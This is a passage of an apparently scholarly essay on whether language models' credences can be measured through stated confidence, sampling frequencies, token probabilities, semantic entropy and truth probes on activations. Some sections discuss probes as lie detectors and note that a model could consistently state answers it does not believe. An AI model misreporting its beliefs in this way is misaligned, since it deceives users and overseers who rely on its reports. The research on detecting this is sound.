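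We can't tell from these figures, or from calibration scores, whether reported confidence tracks a credence. A model could get an AUROC of 0.956 by learning which questions models tend to get wrong, and one of 0.28 by believing the answers it makes up and reporting that belief accurately. Even in the low-scoring case, the reported confidence carries some information, since reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.72.

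Mason and Anand also prove a theorem about honest answers, which again concerns truth rather than credence. In their example, someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one world the study exists, and an honest model should give its conclusion. In another there is no such study, and an honest model should decline to answer. A model given only the question has the same probability of each reply in both worlds. It can't be more than 50% likely to give the right conclusion in the first world and more than 50% likely to decline in the second, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. But the model's internal state is also the same in both worlds. If its credence depends only on that state, the credence is the same too, and a perfect measurement of it should give the same result in both.

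### Predicting what the model will do

Kumaran, of Google DeepMind, compared how well a model's reported confidence predicts whether its answer is right with how well it predicts the model's own next decision. He asked each model a question and had it rate its confidence in its answer, without mentioning a later task. He then showed the model its answer again and had it either commit, which would show the answer to an imaginary user, or abstain by saying "I don't know". The design builds on *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which had a phase where the model was told to rate its confidence and give its answer only if the rating was above a stated threshold.

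Reported confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and scale, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. Confidence based on token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two. The result also held for four models that reason before answering.

A model that reported its credences perfectly would show this gap too. If it commits to an answer whenever its credence is above 0.5, its credence predicts its decisions perfectly (an AUROC of 1) but predicts correctness only as well as its beliefs match the facts. Kumaran recognised this, so he removed from the ratings whatever he could predict from the token probabilities, his stand-in for the model's evidence about its answer. If the ratings were only a noisy report of that evidence, the remainder should predict nothing.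 In the models that didn't reason, the remainder of the labelled-scale ratings still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, no better than guessing). Controlling for question difficulty led to the same conclusion, which counts against the idea that the ratings only reflect how hard a question sounds.

Kumaran concludes that reported confidence is mainly a sign of readiness to commit to an answer. This is a problem for users who treat it as the chance that the answer is right, but less of a problem for someone who wants to measure credences. For a functionalist, a credence is a state that guides action, and it can be mistaken. If a model is convinced of a false answer for reasons that its token probabilities don't reflect, the conviction will remain after Kumaran's subtraction, and it will predict commitment but not correctness. Kumaran also says that a subjective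 estimate doesn't have to match the truth to count as confidence.

Readiness to commit depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, as well as on credence. A doctor who is 80% sure of a diagnosis may keep quiet if a mistake could kill the patient, but speak up otherwise. If a model's reported confidence follows its readiness to commit, it will fall when the model becomes more cautious, even if the model's credence stays the same. The model's decision in Kumaran's study was also only another reply about the same answer, with no real user at risk, so a general habit of sounding bold or cautious could have influenced both replies.

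Kumaran did find that the link doesn't come only from the wording. In Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, a probe read the activations just after the answer, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining, and predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. When Kumaran shifted the activations in a direction associated with low reported confidence, after removing the part it shared with token probabilities, the model abstained more often. This is evidence that reported confidence reflects a state that affects behaviour, but the state could be a mixture of belief and caution. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Kumaran ran this intervention on only one model.

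### Changing the wording and the scale

If reported confidence tracks a credence, two ways of asking about the same answer should give similar numbers, as long as the wording doesn't change the credence itself. To test this, Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked how likely it was to be correct. They then asked again with a paraphrase, and also asked how likely the answer was to be *incorrect*, subtracting that number from 1. The new figures differed from the original by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Most reports were fairly stable, but four to nine of the 99 answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, and a similar number moved by 0.2 or more.

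The timing of the question had a larger effect on DeepSeek. The confidence it gave along with its answers averaged within three points of its 91% accuracy. When a separate prompt showed it the same answers and asked how likely they were to be true, the average fell to 78%. At most one of these averages can equal the model's average credence, unless the second prompt made the model less sure.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, ran a harder test, which small models failed. They compared three formats: a number from 0 to 100, five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, in which a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero. Before the experiment, they predicted that each pair of formats would have a rank correlation of at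 least 0.60. A rank correlation is 1 if two formats put the questions in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Across five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and the choice to answer, and 0.247 between labels and that choice. The numbers were also hard to reconcile with the scoring. A model with credence *c* in its answer can expect *c* − 2(1 − *c*) = 3*c* − 2 points from answering, so it should answer whenever *c* is above two thirds. But the models passed 27% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

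The low correlation comes partly from the scales. The models gave a figure of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, which left little variation for another format to match, and a choice between two options can't express fine differences. The models may therefore still have credences, but if so, the 0–100 scale recorded very little about them. A researcher who used only one format wouldn't have noticed this.

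*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* seems to point the other way, but the relevant results are averages, which don't bear on tracking. The small models' stated confidence on exam questions was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and this overconfidence persisted when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. In four of the five models, changing the format moved the results by less than 10 points. However, a model can be equally overconfident on average in two formats while the questions it seems surest about differ completely.

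Good calibration can hide the same weakness. Ghosh and colleagues split the average squared error of each kind of confidence into parts:

squared error = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

*Resolution* measures how far the share of right answers differs between high and low ratings, and *uncertainty* depends only on the overall share of right answers. The models answered 28% of the 842 questions correctly. The five labels had a lower calibration error than agreement between repeated answers, but half the resolution (0.032 compared with 0.064). When the researchers converted the labels to calibrated probabilities, most of the probabilities were below 0.5 and close to the overall share of right answers.

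### What a numeric rating responds to

All of these studies compare a model's report with something outside the model or with another report. Martorell and Bianchi instead compared reports with the internal states the reports were supposed to describe. They studied how happy, interested, focused and impulsive a model was, not how confident, so their results apply to credences only by analogy. They trained a probe for each state in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and asked each model to rate each state from 0 to 9 at every turn of 100 ten-turn conversations.

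The ratings barely reflected the model's state before the question. Even where the association was clearly positive, the probe's reading before the question explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings. The reading after the question, just before the model gave its number, explained 13.6% in such cases. The question had moved the reading by about three standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation where the user carried on without asking it. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. Ramsey worried that offering a bet could change the opinion it was meant to measure. A follow-up question about confidence may likewise measure a state that the question has partly created.

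Martorell and Bianchi also changed the internal states directly, which tests whether ratings track those states more closely than a correlation can. When they shifted a model's activations towards "happy" without changing the conversation, its happiness rating usually rose. Across the four states, such shifts moved ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so the ratings did respond to the states. But the ratings were not specific to individual states, since a rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with each of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state.

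A report of confidence could fail in the same way. It might rise whenever the model's credence rises, and so count as tracking it, but also rise when the model becomes more cheerful or more eager to please. A change in the reported number would then not show which of these had changed. To rule this out, researchers would have to raise and lower a candidate credence inside the model and check that the number follows, then check that it stays the same when they change something else. Kumaran's intervention on Gemma comes close to this test, but he measured how often the model abstained, not the confidence it reported.

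## Answer frequencies and token probabilities

A researcher who doesn't want to rely on a model's reports about itself can use the other two methods, repeated sampling and output probabilities. A model's *answer frequency* for a particular answer is the share of separate runs in which it gives that answer.

When a reply is one token long, counting answers and reading token probabilities measure the same quantity, because counting estimates a probability that the network has already computed. The program picks each token at random, weighted by the network's output probabilities. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70, about 70 of 100 independent runs will produce it, and the share will tend to get closer to 0.70 with more runs.

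The methods can give different results for longer replies. If "David" has a probability of 0.80, and "Fincher" has a probability of 0.95 after "David", then "David Fincher" has a probability of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. But the model might also write "Fincher" or "It was directed by David Fincher", and a researcher using token probabilities would have to add up the probabilities of all such replies. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) points out that OpenAI and DeepSeek reveal only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, and only along the text that the model produced. A researcher who samples repeatedly can instead count every reply that names Fincher. This may partly explain why repeated sampling gave GPT-4o a much higher average confidence on science questions than token probabilities did.

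### Temperature and other settings

Both numbers depend on settings that the user chooses. The network gives each token *k* a score *x*ₖ, called a *logit*, and the *softmax* formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σ exp(*x*ᵢ / *T*), summed over all tokens *i*.

*T* is the *temperature*. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at *T* = 1. Changing the temperature raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 0.5, the squares are 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to 0.84 and 0.16. At *T* = 2, the square roots are about 0.84 and 0.55, which rescale to 0.60 and 0.40. The probability of the likelier token approaches 1 as *T* approaches 0, and both probabilities approach 0.50 as *T* increases.

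Keeling and Street object that a model's credences, if it has any, are presumably encoded in its weights, which the temperature doesn't affect. So a number that moves from 0.60 to 0.84 when the user changes the temperature can't simply be the model's credence.

The temperature setting can even change which answer the model seems surer of. At *T* = 1, a model might give two answers to a question about a film probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. For a question about a river, it might give one answer a probability of 0.50 and ten others 0.05 each. The model then looks slightly surer about the film. At *T* = 0.5, its top answer has a probability of 0.60 for the film and 0.91 for the river.

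Other settings remove unlikely tokens before one is drawn. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, a threshold of 0.6 leaves only the first, so every run gives the same answer and the model looks certain. A threshold of 0.9 keeps both tokens and changes nothing. *Top-k* sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, so a limit of one also gives the same answer every time, while a limit of two changes nothing in this example. Someone who knows the temperature and all the probabilities can undo the effect of temperature, but removing tokens destroys information, because under a limit of one, a top token with a probability of 0.70 produces the same answers as one with a probability of 0.99.

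Keeling and Street themselves suggest a good reply to this objection. Developers typically train models at *T* = 1, so the probabilities at that temperature are the ones that training adjusted. Sampling from all tokens at *T* = 1 reproduces those probabilities exactly. This choice is principled, and Keeling and Street accept that it solves the problem of distortion.

Researchers often choose other settings because they work better for a practical purpose. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) found that a temperature of 0.5 was better than 1 for telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports using 0.5 in a tool that flags errors, but it isn't evidence that frequencies at 0.5 are closer to the model's credences.

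### Why a frequency should match a credence

Keeling and Street say that even with the right settings, we are missing a mechanism that would make the frequencies of a model's answers reflect its credences. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) call the necessary assumption *sampling faithfulness*, meaning that at the chosen temperature, the probability that the model gives an answer equals its credence that the answer is correct. They note that work on repeated sampling usually takes this for granted.

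The assumption would be false of most people. Someone who is 70% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and who wants to be right, will name Fincher every time. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) makes the general point with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Always predicting heads will be right 70% of the time, whereas predicting heads in a random 70% of cases will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A system that always gives its best guess will therefore have an answer frequency of 1 whether its credence is 0.7 or 0.95. Only a system that spreads its answers in proportion to its credences satisfies sampling faithfulness.

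Language models get both kinds of training. Initial training on text rewards a model for matching the text's distribution, which favours spreading answers out. Later training rewards individual answers according to their scores, so a model would get the most reward by always giving the highest-scoring one. Wagner and Abend add that developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities, which limits this effect. A chatbot's answer frequencies therefore come from some mixture of matching and best-guessing, and nobody knows the proportions for a given question.

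Matching has its own problem, because how often people write something differs from how often it is true. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A model could represent bananas as usually yellow and still complete a sentence with "green", because it has learned what writers find worth mentioning.

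Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to state it. That may be good advice for forecasting, but the doubts about self-reported numbers apply again when the goal is to learn what the model believes.

### Bridge principles

To get from the probabilities of tokens to a credence in a proposition, a researcher needs a *bridge principle*, a rule that says which output probabilities correspond to which credence. Keeling and Street consider three such rules and reject them all. To see how they differ, suppose that the network has just read "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and assigns these invented probabilities to the next token:

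| Yes | yes | sure | No | no | probably | all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The *simple* principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes":

cr(*X*) = *p*(Yes) = 0.50.

This is arbitrary, since "yes" and "sure" affirm the proposition just as well. The *additive* principle counts every token that means yes:

cr(*X*) = Σ *p*(*t*) over affirmative tokens *t* = 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.65.

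The same rule applied to the tokens that mean no gives 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 for the claim that Fincher didn't direct the film. The total is 0.85, but credences in a proposition and its negation should add up to 1. The missing probability is on tokens that neither affirm nor deny, which can include irrelevant words such as "triangle". The *normalised* principle leaves these out:

cr(*X*) = affirmative / (affirmative + negative) = 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.20) ≈ 0.76.

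It makes sense to ignore "triangle", which expresses no opinion about the film, but the principle also excludes "probably", which does express one. Keeling and Street object that it is inconsistent to count "Yes" and "No" because of their meaning but disregard the meaning of "probably". Including "probably" would require combining the probability of the word with the degree of confidence it expresses, and they see no obvious way to do this.

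Rewording the question, for example as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", can also change the probabilities, even though the proposition is the same. Anyone who uses a rule based on one wording needs a reason to prefer that wording to the others.

### Imprecise or unreliable?

These objections show that none of the three formulas gives the exact credence, but not that the formulas are unreliable. In the example, if we exclude the irrelevant tokens and count "probably" as anything from half a "yes" to a full one, the result ranges from 0.70 / 0.95 ≈ 0.74 to 0.75 / 0.95 ≈ 0.79. The normalised figure of 0.76 falls within that range. This uncertainty doesn't matter if a researcher only wants to know whether the model considers the claim more likely than not.

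The range is much wider when a model rarely begins its reply with a plain yes or no. Suppose "I" has a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.08 and "No" 0.02. The normalised principle gives 0.80 but uses only a tenth of the probability. The replies that begin with "I" might continue "I believe so" or "I don't think so", so the true share of affirmative replies could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.98. The researcher can at least see this failure, and can fix it by letting the model finish its sentences.

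A better formula can't fix a failure of sampling faithfulness. All of these calculations assume that a model with a credence of 0.76 will divide its probability between yes and no in roughly that proportion. If the model instead gives its best guess, "Yes" will have a probability near 1 for any credence above one half. The calculations would then give about the same result for a credence of 0.6 as for one of 0.95.

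Matta and colleagues found large errors of about this kind. They worked with Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model that reasons before it answers, and 1,500 factual questions from SimpleQA, a difficult collection. They sampled 16 answers to each question, asked the model whether each answer was true, and computed

*p*(True) / (*p*(True) + *p*(False)),

which is a version of the normalised principle. Different answers to the same question can't all be right, so credences in them should add up to no more than 1. Yet the totals were off by 4.1 on average, which is possible only if the model rated several rival answers as almost certainly true. The researchers point out that such a result could mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the method misreads them. In both cases, it would be a mistake to take one of these readings as the model's considered opinion.

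Reasoning before the verdict probably makes this worse. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models acted as judges and wrote out their reasoning before giving one of four verdicts. Across 279 replies, the probability of the chosen verdict was never below 0.99998. By the time a model reaches the verdict token, its reasoning has usually made the verdict clear, so the probability measures how predictable that token is rather than how close the decision was.

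Rewording a question may have a fairly small effect on how often a model gives its most common answer. Matta and colleagues also phrased each of 1,500 facts in two ways and sampled 16 answers to each phrasing. The frequency of the most common answer differed by 0.163 on average between phrasings, but much of that difference could be sampling noise. With only 16 samples per phrasing, a model with a 70% chance of giving its usual answer under both phrasings would still show an average difference of about 0.13.

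A small change in overall accuracy doesn't show that a model's individual answers are stable, because changes from right to wrong can offset changes from wrong to right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The model's accuracy fell only from 76.3% to 73.7% when its answer to each original question was replaced with its majority answer across paraphrases.

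Keeling and Street allow that averaging over many wordings might help, although they think this would need its own justification. The usual justification, that averaging reduces noise, applies if the differences between wordings are small and tend to cancel out. But if one wording gave 0.9 and another gave 0.2, an average of 0.55 would describe neither, and it would be more natural to conclude that the model has no single credence or that its credence changes with the wording.

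### Grouping answers by meaning

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues developed a counterpart to the additive principle for full sentences. They wanted to measure how uncertain a model is about its answer, ignoring uncertainty about how to phrase it. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and replies "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The first two replies give the same answer, so Paris has a total probability of 0.9.

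Their measure, *semantic entropy*, uses this grouping. The researchers sample several answers and have a smaller language model check each pair. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question. The probability of a meaning *c* is then the total probability of the sentences that express it, and

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*), summed over the meanings *c*.

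Entropy is 0 when one meaning has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. For the three replies about France, ordinary entropy is 0.94 and semantic entropy is 0.33. Semantic entropy doesn't show which answer is most probable, so a researcher interested in credences would use the group probabilities instead.

Entropy detects wrong answers better when answers are grouped by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested 30 combinations of models and tasks. The average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790 for semantic entropy, which uses this grouping, and 0.691 for ordinary entropy. A version that only counts the answers in each group did about as well, so the method also works on chatbots whose developers hide the token probabilities.

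Someone still has to decide which answers mean the same thing, and that decision affects the result. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes gave a full date and sometimes only the year. The program put these answers in separate groups and classed the model as uncertain, though the answers agreed. Hedged answers are even harder to group. Wagner and Abend ask where "probably heads" belongs, which is a version of Keeling and Street's problem with "probably". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) proposes mapping tokens to phrases and phrases to states of the world. This approach also needs an explicit rule for which phrases share a meaning and what to do with those that fit no category.

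A more basic limitation is that semantic entropy detects only inconsistency. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to catch *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. It doesn't catch a false answer that a model gives every time because it learned a common misconception. This isn't a defect for measuring credence, since a frequency near 1 may accurately reflect a confident false belief. But if a model consistently gave an answer it did not believe, the frequency would also be near 1 and would badly misrepresent the model's credence. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no protection against deception.

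### Why base models are calibrated over meanings

A *base model* has had only the initial training on text, before developers turn it into a chatbot. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) showed that the answer frequencies of base models are well calibrated once researchers group the answers by meaning.

They sampled 50 answers to each question at *T* = 1 and reduced each to a short standard form. The model's prediction was the most common answer, and its confidence was that answer's share of the 50. A model is *semantically calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The team ran more than 650 experiments on models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two collections of maths problems and two of factual questions.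 Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Even those with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, although they got many more answers wrong.

This is surprising because training scores a model on individual tokens and never on meanings. The explanation is that a miscalibrated model would be missing an easy way to improve its score. Take all the questions on which a model's confidence in its top answer is 0.7, and suppose that the answer is right only 60% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the text that actually follows. If we consider only whether that text agrees with the model's top answer, the average penalty is

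−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696.

Had the model given its top answer 0.6 in these cases, the penalty would have been

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673.

Training should therefore push the confidence down towards the true rate. The logarithmic penalty is a strictly proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty. The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. They assume that training finds improvements that are easy for the network to learn. An adjustment to every way of saying "Paris" must begin with the first token, since the model writes from left to right. This adjustment is easy to learn only if the network can estimate, before it writes anything, how likely it is to answer "Paris".

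The researchers tested this by adding a small set of weights to base models and training them to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. On school maths problems, the models that learned to predict this best were also the best calibrated.

The theory also predicts that calibration should fail when a base model writes out its reasoning before answering a maths problem, because the model can't predict beforehand which answer the reasoning will reach. The models were underconfident here. The most common answer was almost always right, but its share was well below 100% because many runs reached a different answer.

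Training with rewards doesn't penalise a model for giving an answer too much probability, so it removes the pressure towards calibration. Many chatbots in the experiments were overconfident. Of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and one trained further on sample conversations were better calibrated than one that had also learned from comparisons between good and bad answers. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the problem to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The Mistral results support a narrower claim, because training on sample conversations did much less harm to calibration.

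They also expect failures on questions that are unlike the training text, or where that text is misleading, as with the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. A model that fits such text well will repeat the misconceptions as often as people write them.

Developers can try to restore the calibration that reward training removes. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when agreement among its sampled answers is a good guide to whether they are right. This could make answer frequencies more useful, but it would not necessarily bring them closer to the model's credences.

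### What semantic calibration leaves open

The result supplies part of the mechanism Keeling and Street found missing. It explains why the frequencies of a base model's answers should match how often those answers are true. It also suggests that the network carries graded information about its answer before giving it, which is some of what a functionalist would look for in a credence.

However, the theory requires the network to represent only how likely it is to give an answer, not how likely that answer is to be true. On familiar questions these two probabilities agree on average, so calibration can't show which one the network represents. Suppose 70% of writers confidently date a historical event to one year and 30% to another. A base model that has learned this pattern will give the majority's year 70% of the time. If majorities of that size are right on 70% of such questions, the model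 will be perfectly calibrated on them. Its answer frequencies could come from a credence of 0.7, but they could equally come from a record of what people write, with no estimate of who is right.

One way to look for an opinion is to check whether answer frequencies obey the rules of probability across related questions. Matta and colleagues compared two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of Fight Club born?", with their second steps, such as "Where was David Fincher born?" In 31% of cases, their model gave its top answer to the full question more often than it gave its top answer to the supposedly easier second step. They treat these cases as violations of probability theory.

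That conclusion is too strong. A model might be almost sure that Quentin Tarantino directed *Fight Club* and that Tarantino was born in Knoxville, but have little idea where Fincher was born. Its credences would be coherent despite the mistake about the film, yet they would still count as a violation. Each sample was again only 16 answers, so some violations must be due to chance. The experiment also used a temperature of 0.5 and a model trained to reason, whereas the calibration result concerns base models that answer directly at a temperature of 1. A similar test on base models would give better evidence of whether their answer frequencies behave like credences.

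The case for answer frequencies is weaker for chatbots. Suppose a base model has a state that represents a 0.7 chance that Fincher directed the film, and the model names him in 70% of runs. Developers then reward it for right answers until it names him every time. The state might survive this training and still determine whether the model looks the answer up when it has a search engine. In that case, the state would still be present in the model's activations, but the answer frequency and token probability would no longer reveal it.

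## Reading beliefs from internal activations

If a chatbot names Fincher every time, its answers don't show whether it is 70% or 95% sure, but its activations might. Researchers look for beliefs in activations with probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. Most of this work goes back to two papers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes on statements labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained them without labels.

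### Training a probe with labels

Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that a model needs some internal notion of truth to predict text well. A writer will probably follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by saying that this is an old misconception, but is more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun" with something about other planets. They also explained how a model could write a falsehood and still represent it internally as false. The model can't change earlier tokens, so it may begin with "Pluto is the smallest", which sounds plausible, and then have no easy way to finish the sentence correctly.

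"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used 6,084 statements on six topics. For most topics, it turned table rows into true statements ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false ones by taking a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). It fed each statement to a model, recorded the 4,096 activations at one layer, and trained a small network to predict from them whether the statement was true.

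The simplest kind of probe is *linear*. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. For example, if there are two activations of 1.0 and 0.5, the weights are 2 and −1, and *b* is 0.5, then the total is 2 and *p* is 0.88. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is near 1 for statements labelled true and near 0 for the others. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and *p* rises as the activations move along it. Researchers call this a *truth direction*. Azaria and Mitchell used a larger probe with three hidden layers, but trained it for the same purpose.

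Each probe was tested on a topic left out of its training data. For Facebook's OPT-6.7B, probes on the best layer averaged 71% accuracy, ranging from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. The average for Llama 2 was 83%. When OPT-6.7B was given a few worked examples and asked whether the statements were true, its accuracy was only 54%. Its activations therefore carried information about truth that its answers did not express.

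### Training a probe without labels

Burns and colleagues wanted a method that would work even where people don't know the right answers. They relied on a rule of logic instead, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turned each question into a *contrast pair*, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for both. From each "Yes" text they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts, and they did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. Then they trained a linear probe, which gives the two texts probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, to make this quantity as small as possible:

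loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The squared difference on the left is the *consistency loss*, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could get a consistency loss of zero by assigning every statement a probability of 0.5, so Burns and colleagues added the *confidence loss* on the right, which is small only if one of the probabilities is near 0. The table shows the loss calculation for the question about cats.

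| *p*⁺ ("Yes") | *p*⁻ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The loss is the same whether the probe classes cats as mammals or as non-mammals. The method therefore sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues mostly chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so probes scored this way could not fall below 50%.

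The loss also makes the method unsuitable for measuring credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that cats are mammals, and a probe reads it perfectly, with 0.60 and 0.40. Its loss is 0.16, and training will push it towards 0.99 and 0.01. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, conclude that such a probe can at best show *what* a model believes, not how strongly. (The same two philosophers later wrote *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*.)

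The method was fairly good at answering questions. Across five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not (82.1% before and 83.8% after). The probe seems to have detected a state that persisted while the model's answers got worse, although the prompt did not mislead most of the other models.

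### The word "not"

If a model believes that the earth orbits the sun, it should disbelieve the negation, so a probe for belief should give a low reading for "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Levinstein and Herrmann tested this in a study published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. They repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on LLaMA 30B, a larger model from Meta, with an extra dataset of 10,000 statements about capital cities. Then they negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 0.50. The ranges in the table cover three layers.

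| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other topics, no negations | Scientific facts | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Other topics, no negations | Negated scientific facts | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| All topics and negated company statements | Negated scientific facts | 0.53 to 0.60 |
| Other topics, no negations | Companies | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Other topics, no negations | Negated company statements | 0.43 to 0.56 |
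| All topics and negated scientific facts | Negated company statements | 0.57 to 0.63 |

An accuracy of 0.37 is worse than guessing, so the errors have a pattern. A probe completely unaffected by "not" would be wrong about a negated sentence whenever it was right about the original, so its accuracy would be about 0.18. The actual probes scored between 0.18 and guessing, as one would expect if they responded mainly to the rest of the sentence.

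In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest that such probes might detect a model's representation of how closely two things are associated, such as Beijing and China. A close association usually means that a plain statement about a city is true and a negated one is false. The probability of the text follows a similar pattern. In Llama 2 70B, its correlation with truth was 0.85 for plain statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France a higher probability than any other country.

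The method without labels did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had a very low loss, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were only 50% to 57% accurate. In the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. They had learned to detect "not", even though subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this. The journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models* adds that only probes with a hidden layer found this shortcut. Linear probes could not, but they found other directions with a low loss and no connection to truth.

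Better training data can largely solve the problem with negation. In 2024, *Truth is Universal* cited Levinstein and Herrmann's result and presented a classifier that classified simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann had expected more varied examples to help, but their main objection is that a probe can pass any such test without detecting truth or belief.

### Other things a probe might find

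To train or test a probe with labels, researchers need statements whose truth or falsity is clear, which rules out "We are morally responsible for our choices" and "France is hexagonal". Among the remaining statements, truth coincides or nearly coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, accepted by scientists or believed by most Westerners. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would score about as well.

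A probe that detects what textbooks contain might score better than one that detects truth if some labels are wrong. One dataset included the sentence that humans have five senses, a claim many textbooks repeat but that isn't clearly true. If that sentence is labeled true, the textbook probe will match the label. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) proposes another candidate for what probes detect, arguing that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true.

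Without labels, there are even more candidates. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can achieve zero loss on the objective used by Burns and colleagues by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether they contain the letter "q". Let *h* be 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the rest, and take a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The consistency loss is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0, and the confidence loss is also 0 because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0.

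The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that they can be linear. To test this in practice, the researchers used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and a set of positive and negative film reviews. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

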